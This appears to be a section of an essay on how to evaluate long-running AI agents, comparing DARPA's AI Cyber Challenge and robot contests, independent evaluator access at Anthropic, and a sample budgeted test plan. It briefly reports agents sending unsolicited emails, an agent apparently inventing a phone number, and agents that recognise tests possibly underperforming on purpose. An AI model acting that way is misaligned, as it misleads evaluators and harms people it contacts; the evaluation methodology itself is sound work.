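Because the limits were equal, Team Atlanta can't have won by having a larger allowance, but the teams did spend different amounts. No team used up either allowance, and DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts their combined spending at $359,000 out of a possible $945,000. Trail of Bits (2025), the runner-up, reports that it and Team Atlanta spent the most on models and that Theori spent about half as much. Across all seven teams, the ranking by model spending nearly matched the ranking by score.

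The link between spending and points does not show that spending raised scores, because a system that crashes stops both spending and scoring. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on and then almost stopped scoring. The likely trigger was Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, which took up about a terabyte of disk space once the systems had prepared it for testing. Lacrosse's main computer ran out of memory and never recovered. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to stability, and say that nobody can tell from a low score whether a system lacked ability or broke down. Several of them belonged to Team Atlanta, which won, though their explanation of the win is a modest one.

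Theori would have come second without the 16.3 points it lost for inaccurate submissions, many of which it made in bursts on one or two projects. Giving every team the same budget rules out differences in budget as an explanation for a result, but it doesn't separate ability from engineering and tactics.

Equal budgets are harder to set when the aim is to compare models. Teams in the Cyber Challenge could all buy the same models, so the contest compared what they had built around those models. Someone comparing two models has to decide whether "equal" means equal dollars, tokens or hours. Equal dollars favour a cheap model that can make many attempts, while equal hours favour a fast one. A company choosing a model will usually care about dollars, but an evaluator can avoid depending on one choice by reporting results at two or three budgets.

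The time people spend setting up each model also needs a limit. An evaluator could allow eight hours, which is what Kapoor and colleagues spent on theirs. She can't equalise her engineers' existing knowledge of the models, but she can report which one they normally use.

### Testing the parts separately

The Cyber Challenge scored finding security holes separately from repairing them, much as RoCKIn tested a robot's grasping apart from its household jobs. The separate scores showed that 42-b3yond-6ug, which finished sixth overall, was second-best at finding holes. It lost most of its repair points because of a bug in the software that submitted its repairs.

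Both scores came from the same long run, so a breakdown could still affect either. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran some of the tools alone, under laboratory conditions. One repair tool from Team Atlanta's system fixed a hole in Wireshark that the full system had failed to fix in the final. Team Atlanta had set a limit of 30 minutes per hole so that the system could handle dozens at once, and compiling Wireshark used up most of that time.

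An evaluator could do something similar with the app experiment, in which the agent never had to respond to a rejection. She could write 20 imitation rejection letters, each with a different complaint, and give each to a fresh copy of the agent and its project. This would cost much less than 20 full runs and wouldn't take up Apple's reviewers' time, although the complaints in imitation letters may be easier to resolve than those from real reviewers.

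Unlike with a robot, an evaluator can also save a software agent's long run at regular intervals and restart it from any of those points. In Kirgis and colleagues' research test, for example, one agent settled on a method after only five hours. Restarting 20 copies from the fourth hour would show whether the agent nearly always settles so early or did so only in that run.

An agent's parts are harder to separate than a robot's, because the same model plans the work, does it and checks it.

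### Rules and records

Pippine and colleagues advise organisers to fix the rules several months before a contest, even if the rules are imperfect. They say organisers can be tempted to adjust the difficulty so that more teams finish and the event looks more successful. Evaluators of AI agents face the same temptation. DARPA had 23 teams who would notice a change, but an evaluator working alone can redefine success halfway through a run without anyone else knowing.

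An evaluator can limit her own discretion by publishing a plan before the first run that counts. The plan should state the task, the number of runs, the definition of success and the help people may give the agent. It also makes failures harder to hide, because readers who know she planned eight runs will expect eight results.

Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording when, why and how people intervene. A count of interventions alone can mislead, because some help more than others. When their agent couldn't find its login details, a person suggested reusing the details it already had, but the agent instead found a stored key. That suggestion may have been little more than a nudge, whereas Papailiopoulos's suggestion to use bytes may have supplied the crucial idea.

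They also recommend publishing the logs and have published their own. Logs from a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so no single group can read them all, and outsiders may find what it missed. However, some mistakes need to be caught during the run. In AI Village, a long-running project in which several agents share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals, agents have tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues suggest having a second agent watch for such mistakes.

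Incomplete records made the Cyber Challenge hard to analyse afterwards. Teams chose which data to send to the organisers, whose system was designed for scoring and live monitoring. When Zhang and colleagues later tried to find out why several systems had stalled, they could offer only likely explanations. They want future organisers to record intermediate results, decisions and the state of the computers. DARPA also had to correct the number of planted vulnerabilities from 70 to 63, which raised the share that the systems had found from 77% to 86%.

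### Putting someone else in charge

In its robot contests, DARPA chose the tasks, built the course and kept the score. AI companies usually do all of this for their own showcases, but some have started to give outsiders access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have "employee-like access" to the company. Dmytro Syzov (2026) reports on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams.

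Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data and details of its models' design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR gives its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also described Anthropic's right as covering any non-public information in the assessment, which sounds broader than a few narrow categories.

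METR used its freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the company's view that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can see the disagreement but have to trust METR about some of the reasons for it, whereas spectators at a robot contest could see for themselves whether a robot had fallen over.

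This kind of access could be useful for one-off evaluations. An evaluator with a desk at Anthropic could find out how many times the company ran the compiler project with its final model, and publish the number without revealing any secrets.

The terms would matter a lot, though. A company that could delay publication could hold back a bad result until a newer model had replaced the one tested. It could also leave out failed projects if it could limit which ones the evaluator studied. The best terms for this purpose would let the evaluator choose the task, see every attempt and always publish the number of runs and failures.

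Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence as well as access, and that independence includes holding no equity in the company. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, added that tests should be repeatable, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

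### Problems that robots don't have

In 2001, RoboCup's organisers secretly changed the simulator so that players could run at only half their normal speed on one half of the pitch. Human spectators could see that something was wrong, but none of the software players could diagnose it.

AI agents are much more perceptive than robots and often recognise that they are being tested. Kapoor and colleagues think that hiding this from the best models is "increasingly a lost cause", partly because a future agent might come across the published plans while doing the task. They argue that a success demonstrates an ability whether or not the agent knew about the test. This is convincing, but a failure is harder to interpret because an agent that recognises a test could deliberately underperform. Knowing about the test may also change how an agent behaves. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their agent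 may have invented a phone number for Apple because they had told it about the evaluation.

Published tasks can also leak into a later model's training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Robot teams practise on published courses too, but they do so knowingly. The Cyber Challenge's organisers wrote most of the security holes by hand so that models would not have seen them. The unpublished research questions in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also avoid the problem, but each does so only until its paper comes out.

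Publishing logs is risky because a log of a successful run is also a worked solution. An evaluator who wants to reuse a task could share the logs with other researchers under an agreement and publish them when she retires the task. Or she could prepare several similar tasks and use up one at a time, as DARPA did when it moved its desert race to a new course.

The internet changes even if the model doesn't. An agent that tries to publish an app next year may find advice that didn't exist this year, including Kapoor and colleagues' logs. Cutting off the internet, as DARPA did, solves this but makes the test less realistic. If the agent needs the live internet, it helps to run the old and new models in the same week so that both can find the same pages.

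However, the old model has to be available. RoboCup could replay the 2015 champion because teams release their programs, and anyone can keep a copy. Most leading AI models run only on the computers of their developers, who can withdraw them. When Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Code, they had to use the closest version that was still available. DARPA arranged for all seven finalists to publish their systems, but the code may outlast the models it depends on, because about 94% of the teams' spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI.

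An open-weight model, which anyone can download, is a more durable reference. It will usually be weaker than the best closed models, but an evaluator could still run exactly the same model in five years.

### When one success in a hundred is enough

A robot that can climb a damaged staircase only once in every hundred attempts is of little use to a rescue team, because each failed attempt may end in a fall that damages it.

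An AI agent that succeeds in 1% of its attempts can be very useful or very dangerous. At $25 an attempt, 1,000 attempts cost $25,000 and produce ten successes on average. The chance of getting none is less than 1 in 20,000.

This works only if failures do little harm and successes are easy to recognise. Searching for security holes meets both conditions. A failed attempt wastes some computing time, and when an input crashes the program, the attacker knows the agent has found something. In the Cyber Challenge, a success cost about $152 on average. Giving refunds to customers meets neither condition, since every mistake costs money and the company may not notice it.

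The attempts also have to differ. If an agent fails because it misunderstands the task the same way every time, a thousand copies will all fail.

When rare successes matter, a few failures provide little reassurance. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds less than 1% of the time, an evaluator would need 299 failures in a row. That would cost about $7,500 at $25 a run, and $299,000 at $1,000 a run.

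### A $20,000 test

Suppose an evaluator has $20,000 and wants to know whether a new model can rebuild a museum's outdated catalogue program in a modern programming language. Each run costs about $1,000 and takes place in a sandbox without internet access. She could divide the money like this:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Two shorter dry runs on a different program | $1,000 |
| Eight runs of the new model | $8,000 |
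| Four runs of an older model | $4,000 |
| 40 short tests of separate parts of the job, at $25 each | $1,000 |
| Expert judging of 12 results, at $300 each | $3,600 |
| Reserve for replacement runs | $2,400 |

She would then proceed as follows:

1. An outside programmer chooses the museum program from several candidates and writes tests for the finished version. Neither the evaluator nor the model's developer sees the tests until all the runs are over.
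2. The evaluator spends eight hours setting up each model and uses the dry runs to find faults in the setup.
3. She writes a plan with the exact model versions, prompts, spending limits, number of runs and definition of success, and gives it to the outside programmer. She publishes everything in it that doesn't give the task away.
4. She alternates the models, with two runs of the new one for each run of the old one. People may restart crashed software and answer questions from a prepared list. If anyone gives other help, she records it and counts the run as a failure.
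5. She replaces a run only if it breaks for a reason listed in the plan, such as a power cut, and replaces at most two.
6. If the new model's first four runs all fail, she stops. An agent that succeeds half the time would fail four times in a row only once in 16 tries. She can spend the money for the remaining runs on a different setup, which she reports as a separate test.
7. The expert applies the outside programmer's tests, reads the code and decides whether each result meets the definition of success, without knowing which model produced it.
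8. The evaluator publishes every result, including the runs she replaced, with the costs and the hours of human work.

The 40 short tests might cover reading the museum's old data files and repairing a deliberately broken search page. They would help explain a failure but wouldn't count towards the main result.

The table shows what the evaluator could conclude about the new model's success rate. Each limit is a one-sided 95% bound, like those for unbroken runs of successes or failures.

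| New model's result | Success rate is at least | Success rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4, then stopped | 0% | 53% |
| 3 of 8 | 11% | 71% |
| 6 of 8 | 40% | 95% |
| 8 of 8 | 69% | 100% |

These ranges are wide, but much narrower than the 5% to 100% that a single success allows. The older model's runs could also show whether the ability is new. If the new model succeeds six times out of eight and the old one fails all four times, there is about a 3% chance that two equally good models would produce a gap this large in the new model's favor. If the new model succeeds only five times, the chance is about 7%, and the evaluator shouldn't claim an improvement on that basis alone.

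An evaluator with $20,000 would spend all of it on one run of a project as large as Anthropic's compiler. She could instead shrink the task, for example by asking for a compiler for a much simpler language, and run that several times. If she needs the full task, she can still write the plan, keep the logs and ask an outsider for hidden tests, which all cost little compared with the run. Regehr's randomly generated programs would have made good hidden tests for the compiler.
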